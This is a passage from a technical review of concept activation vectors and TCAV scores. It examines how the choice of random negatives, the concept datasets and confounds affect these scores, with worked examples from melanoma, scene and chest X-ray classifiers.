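where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the chance is 76% with 50 random images and 99% with 500. If $\mu$ is zero, it is 50% for any number of images. The measured sensitivity gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss.

Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for photographs whose sensitivity is at or near zero. Averaging over many zebra photographs doesn't cancel their effect, because the same CAV determines the sign of every sensitivity, so one new draw of negatives can flip many signs together. In most of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off while the variance of the CAV kept falling. Only sensitivities of exactly zero cause permanent variation, because the signs of small ones eventually settle,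 though perhaps only after far more than 300 images.

The size of the problem varies a lot. For the three texture concepts in ResNet50, the fitted standard deviation at 300 images is below 0.08 at both layers. Variation that small would rarely change a conclusion unless the score is close to 0.5. At one layer of BERT, a language model, the standard deviation is 0.15 with logistic regression. In the census network, it is 0.32 for the concept "male" with a support vector machine at the first hidden layer, so two runs could easily give scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

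Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts to recalibrate the sample size for each new network, layer or implementation. For a stable vector, for example to remove a bias from a network, they recommend using the difference of averages and as many random images as the budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend several runs with a modest number of images each. When they divided 2,000 random images among more runs, the variance of the average score fell roughly in proportion to the number of runs, even though each run had fewer images.

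### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

Another solution is to change the score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) do this in *α-TCAV*, a follow-up to their work on CAVs as random quantities. They replace each photograph's yes-or-no contribution with one that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, a photograph with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, which is close to 1 for a large positive sensitivity, close to 0 for a large negative one and exactly one half at zero. Increasing $\alpha$ makes the transition sharper, and the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

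For a class of $m$ photographs, they first divide each sensitivity by its own uncertainty:

$$\text{smooth score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of photograph $x_i$'s sensitivity across repeated draws of the images, and $\kappa$ sets the sharpness. If the CAV is a difference of averages, the analyst can estimate $\tau_i$ without redrawing. Taking the dot product of each probe image's activations with the gradient for $x_i$ gives one number per image. The estimate of $\tau_i^2$ is the variance of these numbers among the positives divided by the number of positives, plus the same quantity for the negatives.

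Suppose a photograph's sensitivity is 0.2 times its uncertainty in one draw and −0.2 times in the next. The ordinary vote drops from 1 to 0, while the smooth vote with $\kappa=1$ drops from 0.58 to 0.42. When the sensitivity is three times its uncertainty, the smooth vote is 0.999, so clear cases hardly change.

Schnoor and colleagues highlight two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if the errors follow a bell curve and the analyst had no prior expectation either way. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ separate runs and no greater variance.

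They tested both on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs with labelled attributes, using ResNet-18 with its image-processing layers fixed. The tests covered ten attributes and ten bird classes, with 250 redraws for each budget of 40, 160 or 400 images. The version that imitates five averaged runs had the lowest variance of the four methods, and the ordinary TCAV score had the highest. Smoothing barely changed the ranking of concepts, so it matters most to an analyst who interprets a single score or compares two that are close.

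### Several runs or one large one

Given a fixed number of images, Wenkmann and Garreau would split them among several runs and average the TCAV scores, while Schnoor and colleagues would put them all into one CAV and use the smooth score.

The formulas in the α-TCAV paper show the trade-off. The table gives one photograph's contribution to the score when the analyst uses the whole budget at once and when the analyst splits it five ways. "Neutral" means the true sensitivity is zero, and "clear" means it is twice its uncertainty under the full budget.

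| Method | Neutral: average (standard deviation) | Clear: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes-or-no vote | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| Five CAVs, average of yes-or-no votes | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.81 (0.17) |
| One CAV, smooth vote, κ = 1/2 | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.12) |
| One CAV, smooth vote, κ = 1 | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

For the neutral photograph, splitting the budget more than halves the spread, which is the benefit that Wenkmann and Garreau describe. For the clear photograph, splitting lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.81 and slightly increases the spread, because each of the five CAVs is noisier and more votes have the wrong sign. Averaging runs therefore makes strong concepts look weaker than they are. The smooth vote with $\kappa=1/2$ gives the same averages as the five runs, but with less spread.

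Wenkmann and Garreau divide up only the random images and use every concept image in every run, whereas Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples. Averaging Wenkmann and Garreau's runs therefore reduces the error from the random images, but not the error from having few concept images, which all the runs share.

On this evidence, one CAV trained on all the available images is the better choice for the direction, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it when the vector matters more than the score. The theoretical case for the smooth score is good, but the supporting evidence from real images comes from one collection of bird photos and one type of network. An analyst who reports the ordinary score should average several runs and state how many images each run used, because that number affects both the expected score and its spread.

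### What redrawing cannot reveal

All these methods deal with random error. The original test uses the same positives in every run, so a confound they share is present every time.

In the invented "striped" dataset, 90% of the positives and 30% of random photographs are outdoor scenes. In a set of 120 random negatives, the share of outdoor scenes varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A draw would cancel the confound only if it contained 90% outdoor scenes, which is 14 standard deviations above the average and will not happen in 500 draws. If the network's zebra logit rises with outdoor scenes and does not depend on stripes, the TCAV score for "striped" is 1.0 in all 500 runs. That is the strongest possible result in a test against 0.5, but it supports the wrong conclusion that the zebra logit depends on stripes.

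Larger negative sets don't remove the outdoor component either. Under Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem, they bring the CAV closer to the limit $v_\infty$, which includes that component.

The bird experiment shows the same effect in real data. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute can partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore computed a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. Relative to this reference, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly as the budget grew from 40 to 400 images. They explain that the random error had shrunk, which made the systematic difference between the two directions more visible. They add that smoothing cannot remove this kind of confounding.

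An analyst can also redraw the concept images, but usually only from the same source. Martin randomly removed 30 of the 34 training images for "striped" and repeated this 50 times. The TCAV scores stayed within a fairly narrow range, so the result did not depend on a few odd pictures. But all the pictures came from the Describable Textures Dataset, so every subset showed textures that fill most or all of the frame. Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept images generally made the CAV steadier, but they caution that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

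### Is 0.5 the right comparison?

The original test assumes that a meaningless concept would average 0.5 over the runs. This is true on average over many meaningless concepts, but any one of them may average higher or lower.

Suppose an analyst takes 50 random photographs, calls them a concept and tests them against 500 new random sets of the same size. By chance, the 50 photographs include a few more beaches or a few fewer dogs than usual, and this imbalance affects all 500 CAVs. If the CAVs are differences of averages, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.5, because half of the random variation in each comes from the shared positives. The scores can therefore be consistent even though the concept is meaningless.

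The effect is greatest at a layer where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, as it is just before the output of many networks. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so every CAV scores either 0 or 1. If the averages follow a bell curve, the share of the 500 runs that score 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which 50 photographs serve as the concept. The t-test finds no significant difference from 0.5 only if this share is between about 45% and 55%, so about 90% of meaningless concepts would test as significant, instead of the intended 2.5%. In earlier layers, the gradients differ between photographs, so the error rate should be lower, but a test on 500 runs can still detect a small and meaningless departure from 0.5.

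A better comparison uses random-against-random CAVs, in which one random set stands in for the concept. Martin trained such probes on Inception V3. Their accuracy was no better than guessing, and their average TCAV score at the middle layer was 0.51. Swapping the two random sets turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so the average should be near 0.5 and the spread of scores is more informative. Martin found that the scores of random CAVs varied more in layers closer to the output, and most at the last layer tested. A score of 0.9 could therefore be unusual for a random CAV at a middle layer but common at the last one.

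To use this as a test, the analyst runs multiple random sets through the whole procedure, each with as many redraws as the real concept, and checks where the real concept's average score ranks among theirs. The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 sets, a concept that scores higher than all of them has a one-sided p-value of 1 in 21, or about 0.05, no matter how many redraws each gets.

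Random CAVs can also show which sensitivities are too small to count. At the last layer, Martin got the same TCAV score for "striped" with images of noise as with photographs of zebras, and "dotted" scored the same as "striped". In a single example, counting only sensitivities above 0.05 removed nearly all of the noise images from the score and none of the signal from the zebras. Martin then proposed calculating the threshold from the sensitivities of 150 zebra photographs to 20 random CAVs, setting it two standard deviations above their average.

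Comparing a concept with random sets is stricter than comparing it with 0.5, but it doesn't detect a confound either. The "striped" positives share both stripes and outdoor scenes, whereas random photographs have no systematic feature in common. If a concept beats the random sets, its images differ from ordinary photographs in some way that affects the class, and the outdoor scenes would be enough of a difference. To expose the confound, the pretend concepts would have to share it. They could be, for example, sets of photographs that are 90% outdoor scenes but have no more stripes than usual.

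## What changes when the negatives are chosen instead of drawn at random?

If a concept is common in an image collection, as diagnostic signs can be in a medical collection, negatives drawn at random from that collection often contain the concept. Choosing negatives by label may then work better. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches on photographs of skin lesions.

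### Probes for a melanoma classifier

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used CAVs to find and remove a classifier's reliance on artefacts such as dark corners, which appear when a round aperture blocks the edges of the photograph. In ISIC, a large collection of lesion photographs, dark corners are much more common in melanoma images than in benign ones. Yan and colleagues trained a network on a dataset in which every melanoma image had dark corners. On test images where dark corners were not tied to melanoma in this way, the network recognised only 23% of melanomas. After they made it ignore the corners, it recognised 85%.

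Nicolson and colleagues ran a similar study with a ResNet50 they trained on ISIC 2019 to detect melanoma. Its AUC was 0.91, so it scored a random melanoma higher than a random benign lesion 91% of the time. They took their clinical concepts from derm7pt, a set of 1,011 lesion photographs with expert labels.

Ten of the 12 clinical concepts form five pairs of opposites. Vascular structures (blood vessels), streaks, dots and globules, and the pigment network can each be regular or irregular, and pigmentation can be typical or atypical. An image can also be labelled "absent" for any of these features. Nicolson and colleagues added three artefacts, which they labelled by hand: dark corners, dark borders (blacked-out rectangles) and rulers.

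Nicolson and colleagues used 70 images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each, with a different random seed for the negatives each time. With random negatives, the probes for clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With negatives labelled "absent", accuracy rose to 60–75%. The artefact probes reached 80–90%, and the researchers think this is because artefacts are simpler.

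Yan and colleagues had found a similar gap, with 62.5–77.5% for the clinical concepts and 100% for the artefacts. They do not say where their negatives came from, so we can't tell from their figures which choice of negatives works better.

### Higher accuracy on an easier task

In his doctoral thesis, Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, suggests that random negatives did badly because the clinical concepts are not rare in this dataset. If a share $q$ of the negatives contains the concept, even a perfect detector appears to misclassify those images, and its measured accuracy is

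$$1-\frac{q}{2}$$

If a third of the negatives contain the concept, a perfect detector can reach at most 83% accuracy. Its accuracy would fall to 65% only if the concept appeared in 70% of the negatives. Regular and irregular streaks can't both be that common if each image has only one of the three labels. Contamination probably contributed to the low accuracy, but the probes must also have been poor detectors.

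The improvement with "absent" negatives may also come from an easier task. A probe for regular streaks can separate its positives from streak-free images by detecting streaks of any kind, without learning what makes them regular.

Suppose a probe can't distinguish regular from irregular streaks at all. It classifies as positive 67.5% of images with either kind and 32.5% of images with no streaks ("absent" images). Tested on regular streaks against absent images, it is 67.5% accurate. If the negatives are instead drawn at random, and are one third regular, one third irregular and one third absent, the probe correctly rejects only 44% of them, and its overall accuracy drops to 56%.

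These invented numbers fall within both ranges that Nicolson and colleagues measured. They show that accuracy could rise by about 12 percentage points without any change in the probe, but they don't prove that the real probes ignored regularity.

### Why opposed concepts can get similar CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared the directions of the CAVs. They expected CAVs for opposed concepts to have negative cosines, as CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often did in their synthetic images, or at least to be less similar to each other than to other CAVs. With "absent" negatives, the opposed concepts were often the most similar pairs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures and a zero or negative cosine with every other CAV.

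Their hypothesis is that the two concepts resemble each other because they share a negative set. The difference of averages shows how this could happen. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average activations for regular and irregular vessels, and $\mu_0$ the average for images without visible vessels. The two CAVs, before scaling, are

$$v_1=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad v_2=\mu_2-\mu_0$$

Both contain $-\mu_0$. Multiplying out their dot product gives

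$$v_1\cdot v_2=\mu_1\cdot\mu_2-\mu_1\cdot\mu_0-\mu_2\cdot\mu_0+\mu_0\cdot\mu_0$$

If the three averages are perpendicular and have the same length $L$, the first three terms are zero and the last is $L^2$. Each CAV has length $\sqrt{2}L$, so

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=\frac{L^2}{\sqrt{2}L\cdot\sqrt{2}L}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The two concepts in this example have nothing in common, yet their CAVs are only 60 degrees apart. The angle is the same whenever the three averages are equally far from one another, whether or not they are perpendicular. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the two CAVs are the sides that meet at the "absent" corner.

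A shared negative set produces this similarity only when it differs from both concepts in the same way. Random negatives also come from one source for all concepts, but that source includes the concepts themselves. If it contains regular, irregular and absent images in equal numbers, its average lies at the centre of the triangle. The CAVs then run from the centre to two of the corners, and their cosine is −0.5.

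That common difference may be a real feature. Images of regular and irregular vessels both show vessels, and the "absent" images show none, so both CAVs should point partly towards "vessels". It may also be a confound, if lesions without visible vessels tend to differ in colour or size. The cosine alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Does the hypothesis fit the measured similarities?

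Nicolson's thesis gives the cosines for a layer near the network's output. They are all small, partly because the CAVs are noisy. Two CAVs for the same concept, trained with different draws of negatives, had an average cosine of only 0.27–0.33 with random negatives and 0.33–0.43 with "absent" ones.

Noise also pulls the cosines between different concepts towards zero. Dividing each of these cosines by the square root of the product of the two same-concept cosines roughly corrects for this. The result estimates how similar the CAVs would be after averaging over many draws. The table applies this correction to the five opposed pairs.

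| Opposed pair | Random: measured | Random: corrected | "Absent": measured | "Absent": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Dots and globules | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Pigment network | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

All five cosines rise when "absent" images replace random ones, as expected from the triangle. They rise much less than the predicted change from −0.5 to 0.5, but that prediction assumes equal distances, equal shares and CAVs computed as differences of averages. Nicolson and colleagues trained linear classifiers instead, and the distances and shares may not be equal.

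With "absent" negatives, the opposed concept is the closest neighbour for six of the ten concepts and ties for closest for two more. Of the remaining two, irregular streaks are closer to atypical pigmentation than to their opposite, and irregular dots and globules are slightly closer to the irregular pigment network than to theirs.

With random negatives, the highest cosines are mostly between irregular or atypical signs. Irregular streaks, for example, have a cosine of 0.14 with the irregular pigment network and 0.13 with atypical pigmentation. This grouping makes some medical sense, because Nicolson and colleagues expected these signs to count towards melanoma. The less accurate probes may thus have captured more of the distinction between regular and irregular signs, but cosines this small between such noisy vectors are weak evidence.

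The evidence supports the shared-negatives hypothesis but doesn't settle it. The averages exclude pairs of CAVs from the same draw, so the similarity doesn't depend on two probes using exactly the same 70 negatives. But Nicolson and colleagues didn't vary the sharing of negatives on its own. They could have split the "absent" images into two groups that differ in some known way, such as lesion colour, and given one group to each concept. The similarity would then fall if it came from colour, but remain if it came from the presence of vessels.

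### Plausible scores without an interpretation

The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. For many clinical concepts, the scores were consistent across layers with either kind of negative. Irregular and atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, while the artefacts often had no significant effect. An analyst who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the network reasons much like a human expert and ignores the artefacts.

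Nicolson and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, because they judged that neither set of probes could produce meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical concepts. The probes with random negatives were too inaccurate, and the similarities between opposed concepts suggested that the CAVs with "absent" negatives did not represent their labels.

Their caution is justified, even though they used a stricter significance test than the original. They compared each concept's scores with those of random-against-random CAVs and required a p-value below 0.01. But all 30 CAVs for a concept share the same 70 positive images, so the test can't rule out that a peculiarity of those images produced the scores. Agreement between layers can't rule this out either, because the CAVs at every layer are trained on the same images.

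A medically plausible score can still come from a confound. If irregular streaks usually appear in lesions with uneven colour, a network that responds only to the colour could give streaks the high score a dermatologist would expect.

### Flipping the artefact images

The artefact probes were more accurate, but one of them had a different fault. Nicolson and colleagues checked which parts of the image each CAV depended on. Each position in a layer's grid of activations roughly corresponds to a place in the image. The CAV has a vector of weights for each position, and the length of that vector, called the spatial norm, measures how much the position can contribute to the sensitivity.

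In the earlier layers, the norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as they should be, but the norms for dark borders were high mainly at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the borders were unevenly distributed in the concept images, and that the CAV therefore represented "dark border at the top".

The artefact CAVs were retrained after the probe images were randomly flipped horizontally, vertically or both ways. The flips change how often artefacts appear in each position, and these frequencies determine the vector. If 80% of the borders are at the top and 20% at the bottom, random vertical flips make both positions equally common. The labels stay correct because an image of a ruler still shows a ruler after it is flipped.

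Accuracy improved for all three artefacts, which Nicolson and colleagues take as a sign that the original images were biased. The greater variety of training images could also explain some of the gain. The spatial norms for dark borders became only slightly more even, so the researchers concluded that the network itself represents borders asymmetrically.

With flipping, the TCAV scores were significant at more layers but were still hard to interpret. The network appeared to be sensitive to dark corners, though the scores varied a lot between CAVs. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence on melanoma predictions at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the accuracy of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point. So the earlier impression that the network ignored the artefacts depended partly on how the probe images were prepared.

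Flipping removes only confounds that involve position or orientation, and leaves colour, lighting and lesion type unchanged. The spatial norms for the clinical concepts were highest in the centre, where the lesion is. This shows that the CAVs depend on the lesion, but not which of its features they represent.

### What the probe has to tell apart

A probe for "regular streaks" has a different task with each choice of negatives. The last column below gives the cosine between its CAV and the corresponding CAV for "irregular streaks", assuming that the three averages form an equilateral triangle and the random images contain equal numbers of the three labels.

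| Negatives | What the probe must distinguish | Main risk | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | Regular streaks from the usual mix | Many negatives contain the concept | −0.5 |
| Streaks labelled absent | Regular streaks from no streaks | The probe detects streaks of any kind | 0.5 |
| Irregular streaks | Regular from irregular streaks | The probe can't tell whether streaks are present | −1 |
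| Half absent, half irregular | Regular streaks from everything else | The result depends on the proportions | −0.5 |

Nicolson and colleagues tested the first two. The third is a relative CAV, and it is the best one for testing whether irregularity counts towards melanoma, because the presence of streaks cancels out. Its cosine of −1 doesn't show that it worked, because swapping any two sets reverses the vector.

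The last option keeps the concept out of the negatives but includes its opposite. In the triangle, it gives the same direction as random negatives but a stronger signal, because the negatives contain no regular streaks to cancel part of it. This makes it the natural choice when the label means "regular streaks, as opposed to anything else" and the collection has labels for all three cases. The analyst should still report accuracy on the absent and irregular images separately, because a probe that accepts every image with streaks, regular or irregular, and rejects every streak-free image would be 75% accurate overall.

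## What changes when the concept images come from another dataset?

The lesion study changed only the negative images, but switching to another labelled dataset replaces the concept images as well. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured the effect of switching datasets on one network, a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

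They explained this network once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. They trained on 60% of each dataset, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. For each of 32 common concepts, they fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to the activations just before the network's output.

The probes had an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two CAVs for the same concept, one from each dataset, were nearly perpendicular.

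| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine between the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Tree | 96.8% | 89.2% | 0.172 |
| Road | 98.0% | 91.8% | 0.041 |
| Chair | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| Average of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues give the average cosine as 0.078 in the text of their paper but as 0.087 in its table. The 32 values in the supplement have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is probably the median. Both figures remain in the version published at the CVPR conference in 2023.

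A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but the vectors are not completely unrelated. The layer has 512 activations, and the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.044. Fourteen of the 32 cosines are more than two standard deviations above zero, while about one would be expected by chance.

Each AUC was measured on images from the same dataset as the probe's concept images. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how well the ADE20k probes recognise concepts in Pascal images, or the reverse. Those tests would have shown directly whether the probes had learned something specific to their dataset.

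### Neuron labels and class explanations

Two other methods also gave different results with the two collections. Network Dissection labels a neuron with the concept whose marked regions overlap most with the places where the neuron is highly active. Of the 123 neurons that Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled with both collections, 60 received very different labels according to the main text and 69 according to the supplement. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other changes were trivial, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".

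A neuron can respond to several concepts, so both labels could be correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this for the 69 neurons and found that both concepts highly activated only seven of them. For neuron 239, "horse" had an overlap score of 0.171 in Pascal but only 0.011 in ADE20k, below the usual threshold of 0.04.

A weakness of this check is that a rare concept cannot get a high score. Network Dissection counts each neuron as active on a fixed share of all image positions, usually 0.5%. If horses covered 0.01% of a collection's total image area, even a neuron that responded to every horse could score at most 0.02. Some neurons may therefore respond to both concepts, even though each collection has enough examples of only one to produce a high score.

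Redrawing images from the same collection would show how much the labels change by chance. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 100 random resamples. Network Dissection was more stable than a competing method, CLIP-Dissect, but this result doesn't show how much the scene network's labels would change by chance.

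In the third method, Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's output from each image's concept labels, without CAVs, and used a penalty that favours short lists of concepts. The top concepts for the class "arena/hockey" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the Pascal list included tire and dog, while the ADE20k list began with field and plant. Each list can contain only concepts labelled in its dataset, so part of the change may come from the available labels rather than from the photographs.

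### Do different base rates explain the gap?

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different mixtures of images. They point to base rates, the share of images that contain a given concept. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images.

A concept's own base rate doesn't explain the angle between its CAVs well. Chair has fairly similar base rates in the two datasets, 16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal, yet the cosine between its CAVs is only 0.034. The frequency formula for a difference of averages supports this. With complete labels, every positive image contains the concept and no negative image does, so the concept's weight is 1 whether it appears in 1% or 20% of the collection.

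A CAV depends on how often other features appear with the concept and without it, and this also differs between collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that Pascal images labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. A "bed" CAV trained on Pascal could therefore point partly towards animals, and one trained on ADE20k partly towards other furniture.

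To see how large these differences would have to be, suppose each CAV consists of the concept's direction, with length one, and an extra part of length $L$. If the extra parts are perpendicular to the concept and to each other, the cosine between the two CAVs is

$$\cos=\frac{1}{1+L^2}$$

A cosine of 0.087 requires an $L$ of about 3.2. No confound can have a weight above 1 in the frequency formula, so each collection would need at least 11 confounds that perfectly separate its positives from its negatives, with none shared between the two collections. That is hard to believe if all features have equally long directions, but easier to believe if the concept barely affects the layer, as a bottle might in a network that classifies scenes.

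The probes were also trained classifiers, so their vectors are filters, which depend on how the activations vary together. In the two-sensor example from Haufe and colleagues, the concept affects only the first sensor and the filter is (1, 2). If the noise in a second dataset were correlated in the opposite direction, the filter would be (1, −2). The two filters have a cosine of −0.6, even though the concept affects the sensors in the same way in both datasets. Also computing each CAV as a difference of averages would show whether this happened in the scene network.

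### How much of the gap is noise?

The extra part can also be random error. Pascal's training portion has about 6,060 images, so for a concept found in 1% of them, a probe with 512 weights is trained on only about 60 positive images.

A simplified calculation shows that such a probe can be accurate and still have an unreliable direction. Suppose the activations vary equally in every direction, and the averages of the positives and negatives are 2.5 standard deviations apart. With about 60 positives and 6,000 negatives, a probe that uses the difference between the sample averages as its direction would have an AUC of about 87%, close to the Pascal average. But two such directions, computed from separate samples of the same collection, would have an expected cosine of only about 0.42.

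Noise of this size would explain much, but not all, of the gap between 1 and 0.087. The calculation cannot replace a measurement, because real activations are correlated and logistic regression can be noisier than a difference of averages.

One check would be to compare CAVs trained on two separate halves of one collection. Half of ADE20k's training portion is about 5,920 images, close to the size of Pascal's. If the two halves also gave nearly perpendicular CAVs, the low cosine between the ADE20k and Pascal CAVs would be weak evidence that the choice of collection matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no such comparison in the paper or its supplement.

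The correction for the lesion CAVs depends on the cosine within each collection, which is missing. The table shows 0.0875 divided by several possible values of that cosine, assuming it is the same for both collections.

| Cosine within each collection (assumed) | Cosine between collections after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |

In the lesion study, two CAVs for the same concept had average cosines of only 0.27 to 0.43, even though they shared the same 70 positive images, so values in that range are realistic. With such values, the difference between ADE20k and Pascal would still be large, but smaller than the raw cosine suggests.

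### A within-dataset comparison on chest X-rays

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo made the missing comparison in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025). They trained CAVs on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They used two X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert, with 250 positive and 250 negative images for each CAV. The table gives the average cosine similarities they found for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

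| Comparison | Single CAVs | Averaged CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Within NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Within CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Between NIH and CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Single CAVs from different collections look almost as unrelated as those from ADE20k and Pascal, but single CAVs from the same collection aren't very similar either. Correcting for noise raises the cosine between CAVs from different collections from 0.10 to about 0.42, and the averaged CAVs give the same corrected value.

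The true similarity between the collections may be higher. The cosines between single CAVs have a standard deviation of about 0.25 within each collection, but only 0.08 between collections. This suggests that the within-collection averages include each CAV's cosine of 1 with itself. With ten CAVs per collection, including these values would produce a standard deviation close to 0.25. Without them, the average cosine between different CAVs would be about 0.18 in one collection and 0.13 in the other, and the corrected cosine between the collections would rise to about 0.65.

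Under either interpretation, noise accounts for most of the drop from 1 to 0.10, but changing the collection still rotates the vector by roughly 50 to 65 degrees. The labels may cause some of this rotation, since software extracted them from radiology reports and the two collections used different labelling protocols.

Maksudov and colleagues compare their cosine of 0.10 with that of random vectors, which is near zero. They call their value "very high" for a space with so many dimensions and conclude that concept vectors generalise across datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues implicitly compare their average cosine of about 0.09 with a perfect match and reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

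### Can different vectors give the same answer?

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs but did not report their TCAV scores. Two nearly perpendicular CAVs can have identical scores. For example, if two CAVs of length 1 share only a component of length 0.3 along the concept's direction, their cosine is 0.09. If a logit increases along that direction and depends on nothing else, a step along either CAV raises the logit, so both TCAV scores are 1.0.

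The scores can also be opposite. At the layer just before the output, every TCAV score is either 0 or 1. If the gradient there were unrelated to either vector, two vectors 85 degrees apart would give the same score only about 53% of the time. The published cosines aren't enough to determine which of the scene network's classes would have their scores reversed.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the ADE20k–Pascal comparison on a vision transformer or a vision-language model. The closest work is *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which computed vectors for six emotions in three vision-language models. It used seven sources: three sets of stories, two collections of real faces, computer-generated portraits, and computer-generated scenes. Each vector is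 the average activation for one emotion minus the average over all six, with some unrelated variation removed.

Xing and colleagues found that, within a model, vectors for the same emotion from text and from images pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. They then added the vectors to a model's activations while it processed pictures of faces. In one model, Qwen3-VL, image vectors multiplied the probability of the matching emotion word by about 140 on average and lowered the probabilities of the other emotions. Text vectors had similar effects.

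The image source still affected how the emotion vectors related to one another. Xing and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among the six vectors, using a measure on which 1 means identical patterns. The median was 0.95 for the same source in different models and 0.66 for different sources in the same model. Disgust was closer to happiness and fear to anger with face images from RAF-DB, while disgust was usually closer to anger and fear to surprise with those from AffectNet. An analyst using such vectors to study which emotions a model confuses could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the collection.

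Some evidence also suggests that a direction remains useful on new images. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) takes directions for four visual patterns from one dataset and applies them unchanged to Fashionpedia, a collection of clothing photographs. Results improved in 20 of 28 combinations of model and pattern. This is encouraging for reuse on average, but any particular direction may not transfer.

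### Fewer concept images and stray images

Varying only the number of images from one collection has a much smaller effect than changing the collection. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) extends TCAV to show where a concept appears in an image and to estimate how much it contributes to a prediction. Its CAV is a difference of averages, reduced to one number per channel by averaging over all positions.

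De Santis and colleagues tested the concepts "striped" for zebras and "steeple" for churches at the last layer of a ResNet50V2, repeating each test 50 times with different random subsets. Cutting the concept images from 120 to 30 for "striped" and from 75 to 30 for "steeple" changed the estimated contribution by less than 0.01 on average. The vectors stayed very close to the originals, and even five images gave a rough estimate. The researchers suggest 30 to 50 images per concept, but caution that two concepts and one network are not enough to establish a general rule.

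Each subset was part of the full set it was compared with, which makes their vectors more alike than vectors from two separate samples would be. Any confound in the full set also remained in every subset, as in Martin's test with smaller sets of striped images.

De Santis and colleagues then mixed random images into the positives. Even with 30 random images added to 30 concept images, the estimated contribution rose only slightly. The frequency formula explains why this kind of contamination does little harm. If a share $q$ of the positives consists of random images from the same source as the negatives, the expected vector is

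$$v_{\text{mixed}}=(1-q)\left(\mu^+-\mu^-\right)$$

In the invented "striped" dataset, making half the positive images random shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. Both weights halve, from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.3, so the cosine with stripes stays at 0.83.

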